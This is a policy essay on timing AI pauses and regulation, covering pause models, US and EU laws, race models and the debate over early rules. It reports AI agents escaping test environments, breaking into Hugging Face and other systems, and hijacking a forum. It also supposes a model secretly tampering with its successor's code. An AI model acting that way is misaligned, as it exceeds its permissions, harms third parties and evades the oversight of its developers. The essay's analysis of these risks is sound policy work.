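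| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Probability of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Probability if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both assumptions fail, and even then by three percentage points. Having a pause at all matters far more than choosing the best month. Month 9.2 is also still early in terms of capability, less than a fifth of the way up the scale. If early knowledge faded faster than this, or if useful safety research needed the most advanced models, the best date would be later. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, or how much of it carries over.

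In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, a constant cap that stretches the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because exposure to the risk would last longer with no added protection.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the pause much later, after AGI is ready to deploy but before it is launched. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it, run it under restrictions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and slower progress after that.

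In many of the resulting calculations, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait for months or a few years before deploying it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some, it is even better to speed up the first phase to reach the windfall sooner. If researchers can test the system during the wait, the developer should base the deployment date on the results instead of fixing it in advance, deploying soon if the tests go well and continuing to work on the system if they don't.

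These waits are short partly because Bostrom's paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence could raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On those figures alone, launching at once would lengthen the average life even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97%. Counting future generations as well would justify much less risk. Bostrom explains in a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but put it aside. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

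A safety windfall would be a serious reason to save some delay for the end, whether or not one accepts this ethical view, but the windfall is an assumption. Bostrom's models also differ from Gan's about when a system is dangerous. In Bostrom's models, any catastrophe happens at launch, so a finished but undeployed system poses no such threat while researchers study it. In Gan's model, a lab's most advanced system is dangerous for as long as it runs, so a pause near the end prolongs the worst exposure. Bostrom's late pause therefore makes most sense if developers can keep a superhuman system safely contained while they work on it.

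### Stored compute

An early pause could increase risk when it ends. Chip factories keep working during a pause, so developers would resume with far more compute and perhaps better algorithms. The AI Futures Project warns that this unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement collapses. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

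Gan's calculations only partly support the objection. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab returns with more compute and spends less time at the dangerous levels. This benefit disappears if the pause begins after month 12.8, when the current model is too dangerous to keep running for a year.

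The result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger of building a stronger AI model depends on how large the improvement is, not how fast it comes. Critics of pausing would dispute this. If the same improvement is more dangerous when a lab rushes through it, the faster catch-up could cancel or reverse the benefit of the pause.

When safety research is productive, a fast catch-up has another drawback because it gives researchers less time before the most dangerous models arrive. If the lab pauses in month 1.5 and ends the pause by putting half its compute back into research, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If it pauses at once and then returns only to its original pace, the chance is 15%. A government that orders a pause therefore also needs a rule for how developers may restart.

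### What waiting can cost

Late delay avoids much of this problem but depends on conditions that may not last. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI fully automates coding, but it says a government that plans to wait until then might never act. The government might change its mind, or its experts might still be arguing about whether AI had reached that point when more dangerous models arrived.

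The American lead over China may also be gone by then. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. An early pause would use up some of that year. However, American companies are not yet secure against foreign intelligence services, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. If the companies improved their security during an early slowdown, they might have a larger lead later, when it matters more.

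Waiting also complicates diplomacy. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, expects an agreement between the United States and China to become harder to verify each year, as China makes more of its own chips and the amount of compute in the world grows.

The effect of an early pause on public support for a later one is harder to predict. Bostrom worries that people would see nothing happen, decide the pause had been pointless, and refuse the next one. The AI Futures Project expects early action to set a precedent that makes later action easier. Both effects are plausible, but an early pause would be more likely to make later action easier if the government could show that it had learned something from it.

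### Promising low risk and a short delay

Gan asks when a government worried about its lead could keep two promises: to hold the monthly risk below some ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. In the example, the ceiling is a 4.8% chance of catastrophe a month for the whole industry, and without any safety knowledge the final model would exceed it about 57-fold. If every chip were used for safety research, and that research were as productive as the scenario assumes, closing the gap would take at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the government cannot keep both promises under any policy.

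Gan's main proposal is for the lab to do only safety research for 12 months, then follow its original development path a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, development takes one eighth of its chips at each stage instead of half, and the rest can continue to work on safety. Under this plan, the compute that builds up during the pause makes people safer because the lab does not use it to develop AI faster.

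The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. But customers would get no AI services for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a government insisting on that once businesses depend on them. If officials could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, they could choose a milder plan in which the lab studies safety for 7.5 months and then gives customers about 39% of its compute. This would cut the five-year loss from 13% of the value of the services to 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce the loss from acting early.

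The dates change again if safety research becomes three times as productive and half of early knowledge fades, as in the last row of the table. Under the original ceiling, no 12-month pause works. With a ceiling about three times as high, a pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it started earlier, too much of the knowledge would fade, and if it started later, the lab would already have broken the limit.

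### Building a power before using it

In this last case the government has a little over two months to start its pause, and it would miss that chance if it only began hiring inspectors when the period opened. So the best time to build a power can be years before the best time to use it, and someone who thinks a pause today would be a mistake can still want the government to prepare for one. The members of the AI Futures Project take roughly this position. They disagree about whether strict limits would help now, but they all favour trying moderate ones immediately so that officials and companies learn how to run them.

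Some government powers take longer to prepare than others. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order a simple pause today with almost no preparation. A system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk would take longer, because the assessors need access and a method they can defend. Marsh proposes starting now on a register of advanced chips and on equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Engineers would have to design and test the equipment, and the government would need a few thousand trained installers and auditors. None of this would stop anyone's research until the government chose to use it.

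Governments can also misuse powers they already have. Marsh concedes that more AI expertise in the executive branch could help it take control of the industry, though he considers this a minor risk. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which is harder to do with a compute limit that applies equally to every developer. Early preparation is therefore easier to defend for uniform rules such as compute limits.

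## The case that regulation will come too late

A government can prepare a power years before it needs it, but only if it starts. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk expect governments to start when the most dangerous models already exist. Their case has five premises:

1. AI capability grows faster than legislatures act.
2. Convincing evidence of harm arrives only with the dangerous capability, or after it.
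3. Competent institutions take years to build.
4. Companies, investors and states become harder to restrain as the stakes rise.
5. Some failures are irreversible.

If all five premises are true, officials will lack the staff and political support to act when they become convinced that they must, and they may not get a second attempt. Most of the premises are about how governments and companies behave, so events since 2024 are a fair test of them.

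### How fast legislatures move

The table shows how long recent AI laws took. The European dates come from *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Most of the American dates come from law firms. Alston & Bird is the source for California, and Morrison Foerster is the source for New York, through *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* and the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

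| Law | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Proposal, 2021 | Rules apply, August 2025 | 4 years |
| EU AI Act, all rules | Proposal, 2021 | Rules apply, August 2028 | 7 years |
| California's SB 53 | Veto of an earlier bill, September 2024 | Governor signs, September 2025 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature passes it, June 2025 | Law takes effect, January 2027 | 18 months |

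The European Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which now cause most concern about catastrophe. Parliament and the member states added a chapter on them later.

Technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, caused much of the later delay. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard in October 2026. By the end of June 2026 the EU had postponed the rules on high-risk systems, in a package that EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents as streamlining. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, objected in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU had only given itself more time. The postponement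 matters less for catastrophic risk than it may seem, because the rules on general-purpose models already apply. But the Commission has not yet asked anyone to write standards for those models.

In the US Congress, the prospects for an AI safety law rose and fell within a month. On 10 September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 29 September the two lead negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said that no committee would take up a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

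The same day, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Under the bill, as described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), a safety board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily. His objection is little evidence of how a vote would have gone. Still, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*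 (張, 2026) reports that on 4 November the United States had no federal law setting general rules for private AI systems.

Models improved a great deal in the meantime. On SWE-bench, a test of real-world coding problems, leading models solved 2% of the problems in October 2023, 13.5% in March 2024 and 49% in October 2024, according to Anthropic's October 2024 essay *The case for targeted regulation*. During that year, California debated its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, but did not enact it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, while four years earlier they could barely produce a coherent line. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) records that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without authorisation.

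Slow lawmaking does less harm if a law doesn't depend on the details of the technology. SB 1047 depended on them because it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending longer on each question. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. The paper proposes applying the rules to companies that spend a great deal on AI research, whatever technique they use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with disclosure because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology.

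Officials who already have the legal power can also act within hours. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without a new law. Comparing the speed of AI development with that of legislatures therefore understates how fast an alarmed government can move, at least where the executive has broad powers over trade and national security.

The comparison may also overstate how fast governments need to act. New York took 18 months to bring into force a law that its legislature had already passed, which is as long as the takeoff period in the AI Futures Project's example. A five-year takeoff would leave time for three such laws in succession. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed, and forecasts of a fast takeoff may be wrong. But the coding scores are measurements, and legislatures fell behind the actual rate at which models improved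 between 2023 and 2026.

### Warnings before a catastrophe

Some warnings have come before any catastrophe, so the claim that evidence comes too late is false if read strictly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that do computer tasks with little supervision) got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. In August, 51 House Democrats pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, and *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (CBS News, 2026) covered another.

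These warnings still came after the relevant capability, since agents can break into a company only once they are good at hacking. Amodei describes a similar delay in persuading policymakers, most of whom saw AI in 2023 and 2024 as another consumer app. He thinks the evidence became undeniable only with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking skill was itself the danger. So for cyberattacks, convincing evidence arrived with the capability but before the worst harm.

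The incidents changed what companies disclosed and what politicians argued about. OpenAI's six reports in September were the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also endorsed mandatory testing before deployment and chaired a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, asking a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless but accepts that the breach was serious (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After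 OpenAI Hack*).

By early November none of this had produced a binding federal rule. The voluntary commitments of 29 September went no further than suggesting that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". The governors of California and New York had signed their states' laws before the Hugging Face breach, so those laws were not a response to it.

Politicians fitted the incidents into disagreements they already had. At the September hearing, senators were split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wanted Congress to investigate the companies' failures with a view to regulation. Investigating first is reasonable, but it adds time. Brian Schatz supports mandatory rules and co-sponsored Warner's bill, but even he did not treat the incidents so far as a reason to interrupt the election break.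 He told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and otherwise take up the issue afterwards.

Models that a company uses only internally may give the public no warning. If a model tampered with code it was writing for its own successor, there would be no outside victim to complain, as there is when an agent breaks into another company. Only the developer's staff and monitoring systems could detect the tampering, and the developer would have commercial reasons to keep it quiet.

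OpenAI's disclosures show how unreliable this is even when the harm happens outside the company. In September the public learned from Reuters, not from OpenAI, that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In October OpenAI classed two further incidents as critical, but it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). New York's law would not necessarily have helped, because its 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the developer identifies an incident.

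This gap matters most during a takeoff period, when companies would use their strongest models to build the next ones. To narrow it, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably be using a model before it helped build its successor, and outsiders would have some chance to find the model's faults.

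### How long institutions take to build

New York shows how long it takes to set up a fairly simple institution. The RAISE Act created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. The office named its first full-time employee, a deputy director, in September 2026, about 15 months after the legislature passed the law. On 10 November it opened registration for developers, and the governor announced a research centre at Binghamton University to help review the companies' safety frameworks, with plans for more than 80 researchers. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That was about six weeks before the law took effect.

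These officials have a lighter task than many proposals would give them, because they must check registrations, safety frameworks and incident reports but don't license each model. A year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi still listed basic choices for California to make, such as which companies the policy should cover and how to sort incident reports.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) explains why the more demanding work takes years. A government has to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure ways to test models and share information, and write legal powers that are flexible but lawful. Winter and Bullock expect that a government that starts only once the risks are unmistakable will be too late to respond proportionately. They oppose strict rules for now, so they are not exaggerating the delay to justify them.

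The simple pause that the AI Futures Project describes avoids most of this work. The government would order companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies would keep earning money from existing models but would have no chips for training new ones. Auditors with access could check how the companies use their compute. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be sufficient.

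This answers the claim that an unprepared government can do nothing, but the simple version has weaknesses. Companies could generate training data in advance and use it after the pause, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. The plan also leaves safety researchers without compute, because an inspector would struggle to distinguish their work from capabilities research. In Gan's scenario, this lack of compute shortens the period in which a pause is worthwhile. The AI Futures Project put these proposals together in under a week and calls them tentative. It describes the pause as a stopgap.

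### Whether restraint gets harder

Companies have fought some rules and weakened others. California's legislators dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically hold back any model that had not passed independent safety tests.

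The financial stakes have risen too. Schatz asked the Senate whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Governments have their own reasons to resist regulation. Cruz cited the race with China, and the EU cited competitiveness when it postponed its rules.

But companies have become more willing to accept regulation. 張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year and backed it a month after the governor signed it. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass the Act. The two accounts conflict, unless they refer to different drafts, but Anthropic supports the Act by the end of both.

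Amodei has since asked for more than Anthropic did in 2024, when the company asked mainly for published safety policies, some way to check them, and incentives to strengthen them. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, independent evaluators would have to test models above a compute threshold for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

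One explanation, from the race models, is that companies that would lose too much by slowing down alone may still gain from a common rule. Rising stakes therefore make voluntary restraint harder, though not necessarily a common rule. But the rules that companies have endorsed so far cover disclosure, testing and release. None of the support described here extends to a limit on the speed of research, which would hurt them more, so it is not yet clear whether they would accept one.

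### The eighteen-month window

People often warn that the window for regulating AI is closing. Few give a date, but Anthropic gave one in an October 2024 essay. The company urged governments to act within eighteen months, that is, by the end of April 2026, because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast".

Some governments met the deadline. The EU's rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 a month later, and New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Anthropic had named state laws as a backstop in case Congress was too slow, and the states filled that role. Federal policy moved the other way at first, when Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements in January 2025.

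The forecast behind the deadline held up well for hacking. In about late 2023, Anthropic warned that frontier models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in biological, chemical and similar weapons within two to three years, and Mythos arrived within that period. The record on biological weapons is less clear. In June 2026, Amodei wrote only that such risks "may soon follow".

Whether the window closed depends on what governments were supposed to do in time. If they were supposed to have mandatory safety tests in place before the first model with Mythos's hacking skill, the United States missed its chance. If the window meant any chance to reduce catastrophic risk, it stayed open. Anthropic evidently agrees, since Amodei proposed stricter rules less than two months after the deadline, though he judged governments' early steps "at least a year out of step" with the technology. Such a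 warning is much easier to check if it specifies which measure will stop working and after what event.

### Failures that nobody can reverse

Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Aviation regulators have learned a great deal by investigating crashes and changing the rules afterward. They can do this because a crash kills hundreds of people at most. Nobody could learn from an irreversible catastrophe in this way, so the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate the risk of a company's plans in advance.

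They would be aiming for a far looser standard than aviation's. The FAA allows a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project gives an example limit of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, and expects even that to be extremely difficult to meet. Amodei accepts that AI may, perhaps soon, resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures.

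Some failures can be fixed after they happen. Engineers can patch a vulnerability, and a company can shut down an agent that has broken into a forum. But a lasting loss of control would be irreversible by definition, and so would mass deaths from a pathogen. Acting late is more harmful when the damage is irreversible, but that doesn't make governments slower to act.

Winter and Bullock doubt that it settles the policy question either. Advanced AI might prevent other irreversible disasters, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, and authoritarian states would probably continue their research if democracies restricted theirs. Both objections are stronger against stopping AI development than against inspecting it, because inspection gives up few of the benefits.

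### What a late government can still do

The claims that legislatures and institutions are slow hold, except for emergency orders and simple pauses, which governments can issue quickly. The claim about irreversible failures holds for some dangers. The claim about evidence holds best for models that companies use internally. The claim that restraint keeps getting harder is the weakest, because companies and politicians have become more open to binding rules as the risks have become clearer. Governments will probably still be able to act late, but they will probably do it badly.

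American policy in the summer of 2026 was an early example. On 3 August, two months after the president ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of new models, the administration announced that it had finished the framework on time. But it did not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would begin using them, according to Fortune (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft, but outsiders could not judge whether the reviews would catch a dangerous model. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, called the government's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard". The five senators behind the complaint, including Warner, belong to the opposition party, but the secrecy is documented. Winter and Bullock expect unprepared governments to make this kind of mistake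 on a larger scale, with rules that harm the industry without protecting the public.

Government action could come too late if a company were running a dangerous model internally, no outside victim raised the alarm, and the first serious failure were irreversible. The government might have the power to stop the company but not know that it should. Only someone inside the company could warn the government in time, so inspectors or protected whistleblowers would have to be in place before the company started running the model.

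## Regulating too early, and preparing without regulating

A government that regulates AI early may target the wrong danger, although waiting may leave it unable to act in time. Opponents of early rules think that lawmakers who don't yet understand the technology will regulate the wrong part of it, and that legislatures seldom repeal their mistakes. They add that restrictions deprive society of benefits, including some that would make a catastrophe less likely.

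People can hold this view and still expect AI to advance. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Rob Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that superintelligence will very probably arrive within 20 years. But he worries that early laws could focus on rogue AI when the larger danger is a handful of companies becoming too powerful. Such laws might also cripple open-weight models, which could spread that power more widely. Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, then supported SB 53 a year later, after seeing what the new reasoning models could do.

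### How lawmakers miss their target

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* traces many failed technology laws to their use of proxies. Lawmakers can rarely turn their real purpose into a rule that people can follow, so they use a proxy that is easier to recognise. Instead of "drive safely", they write "speed limit 55". A proxy may cover too much or too little, and a good one may stop working as the technology changes.

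In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. US export controls on supercomputers became outdated as ordinary computers got faster. In 1991 they covered machines capable of more than 195 million operations a second. The Clinton administration raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept controls of this type until 2006.

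AI laws have similar problems. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run behind a leading model. In Europe, legislators defined a "serious incident" for finished AI systems and did not adapt the definition when they added rules for the underlying models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, only one of the four kinds of harm in the definition, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly fit the break-in at Hugging Face.

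The evidence that bad rules are permanent is weaker. Nevada corrected its law quickly, the EU has postponed some of its AI rules, and Biden's reporting requirements lasted little more than a year. Acts of Congress are harder to change, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Agencies can amend their own rules faster, but this also lets an administration remove a useful safety rule it dislikes more quickly.

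### Home taping, nuclear power and the internet

Opponents of early regulation often cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Digital tape let people copy music repeatedly with almost no loss of quality, and record companies sued Sony over it. The two sides settled and then supported the Act, as the law journal article *RIAA v. Diamond* recounts. The Act required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and build in a system that limited copies of copies. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance, but people started keeping music on their computers instead. When the record companies tried to stop sales of the Rio, an early MP3 player, an appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover it. The Rio copied music from hard drives, which the Act excluded because they also held computer programs.

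Ignorance was not the only cause of the loophole, since a Senate report had acknowledged that ordinary computers would fall outside the Act. Writing for the court in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, O'Scannlain (1999) observed that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

The Act shows that a law tied to one device can become useless within seven years. It failed by covering too little, and the Rio stayed on sale, so it isn't evidence that early rules stifle a technology. When a law on music copying fails, record companies lose money and Congress can try again. A similar gap in a law on dangerous AI could do much more harm, particularly if officials trusted the law and stopped looking for other dangers.

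Nuclear power is better evidence that caution can kill people. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discusses a study estimating that the Chernobyl accident reduced the number of nuclear plants in the world by 389 over 38 years, almost entirely because democracies built fewer. The study also estimates that people in those countries lost more than 318 million years of life to the resulting air pollution, equivalent to eight million people each dying 40 years early. According to the post, the study's pollution index is somewhat high, but its conclusion is almost certainly correct.

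However, these losses followed an accident, so they don't show that governments regulated too early. The same is true of the United States. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* describes a surge of public fear in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island failed days after the release of a film about a near meltdown. The country did not commit to another reactor for nearly three decades. One could conclude that stricter safety rules before the first bad accident would have saved the industry from the backlash.

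It is also unclear how much of the decline regulation caused. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for high costs and criticises progressive supporters of nuclear power who deny this. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Costs* notes that the estimated price of one American project rose from $14 billion to $25 billion, but that projects in Finland and France also ran late and over budget. American rules therefore can't be the whole explanation, though Finland and France regulate reactors too.

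Winter and Bullock accept much of the criticism of reactor rules, but point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as militarily important as they expect, no government will leave it entirely to the market. The nuclear case suggests how much harm excessive caution can do. Whether risking that harm is justified depends on how likely the disaster is, and on the fact that a country that has been too cautious about reactors can still start building them again.

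The early internet is the strongest example in favour of restraint. a16z, a technology venture capital firm, calls it perhaps the best example of innovation without permission. Winter and Bullock agree that the American government's hands-off approach looks better in hindsight than the home-taping law. No official could have predicted which online businesses would succeed, and companies found out by trying.

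But the internet was always subject to law. Congress rewrote a central part of its computer crime law in 1996 and banned tools for breaking copy protection in 1998. Courts and later laws could also deal with harms such as fraud and piracy as they appeared, so waiting to regulate was safer than it would be with AI, which could cause an irreversible catastrophe. And people remember the internet as a success for restraint because it turned out well, so it is weak evidence of how often restraint works.

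### A race in which safety rules can do harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use a mathematical model in *To regulate or not* to study when safety rules would leave developers worse off. Teams compete in pairs for AI supremacy in some field. A team that takes precautions needs W rounds of development, and the precautions reduce its payoff in each one. A team that skips them works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. The teams share a small benefit, b, in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B, which they split if they tie.

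A team that always skips precautions has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round, someone may also discover its unsafe work, and then it earns nothing for that round. Each team follows one of three strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move. Teams tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more.

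Han and colleagues call a race "early" when supremacy is near, so that the prize divided by the number of rounds is much larger than b. A government that intervened in an "early" race would therefore be acting late, because the dangerous capability would be about to exist.

In one example, the prize is 10,000, W is 100 and unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast. Leaving aside the small benefits and costs along the way, two safe teams each earn 50 a round. Without disasters, two unsafe teams would each earn 75, and an unsafe team racing a safe one would take the whole prize and earn 150. The table shows average earnings with disasters included.

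| Probability of disaster | Safe team against a safe one | Unsafe team against an unsafe one | Unsafe team against a safe one | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Lowers welfare |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Raises welfare |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Unnecessary |

At 60%, every team would earn more if all were careful, but each does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. At 90%, careful habits spread without a rule requiring them.

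Two formulas give the boundaries. The teams are better off if all of them are safe when

p_r > 1 − 1/s

and safe behaviour spreads by itself when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because an unsafe team's combined winnings against a safe rival and an unsafe one are three times a safe team's. The unsafe team wins a whole prize against the safe rival and half a prize against the unsafe one, while a safe team wins half a prize and nothing. When s is 1.5, the boundaries are 33% and 78%, and a safety rule helps only between them. With more than two teams, the upper boundary rises and regulation helps over a wider range.

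The advice changes if supremacy is far away. Teams then depend on their regular earnings, and the threat of being caught makes them careful. When the risk of disaster is low, they may even be too careful for their collective good, so Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring.

"Welfare" in this model means what the teams earn. A disaster costs the careless team its earnings, and a variant shares that loss among the competitors, but no team can lose more than the race was worth to it. This is why a 20% chance of disaster can look acceptable. If each disaster also cost the public the equivalent of 1,000 a round, or 20 times a safe team's earnings, the 33% boundary would fall to about 2%. So the model supports leaving developers unregulated when accidents mainly hurt the developers themselves, but gives little support for it when an accident could kill millions of other people.

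### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would put the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he defends "permissionless innovation", the freedom to create things without prior approval, against what he calls the "mother, may I" approach.

Thierer argues that people notice accidents but not the inventions that caution prevents. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) quotes Wilbur Wright's advice that anyone who wants perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. Thierer also argues that nobody knows in advance which products and techniques will work. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes markets as a discovery process and fears that officials with a stake in AI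 companies would choose the winners.

Thierer also thinks regulation is nearly permanent. In AEI's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, he favours "soft law", such as voluntary standards, which is easier to change. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the case for it.

The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises Thierer's position as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using narrower laws to deal with specific abuses. His disagreement with supporters of early rules is therefore largely about how much evidence a government needs before it intervenes, and who has to provide it. But by the time a threat from AI is both concrete and near-term, the dangerous capability exists or almost does, so a government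 that follows his rule will intervene late. Wilbur Wright could decide for himself whether to fly because he was risking mainly his own life, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had no say in the decision.

### Waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence is also a policy choice, and one that reduces the evidence a government will get. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies to avoid writing down the dangers of their products, because the documents could help someone suing them.

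A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that these successes contributed to engineers disregarding warnings. They also compare some calls for more evidence about AI to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison is a reason to check who is asking for delay and who pays them, but it doesn't show whether a particular request for evidence is reasonable.

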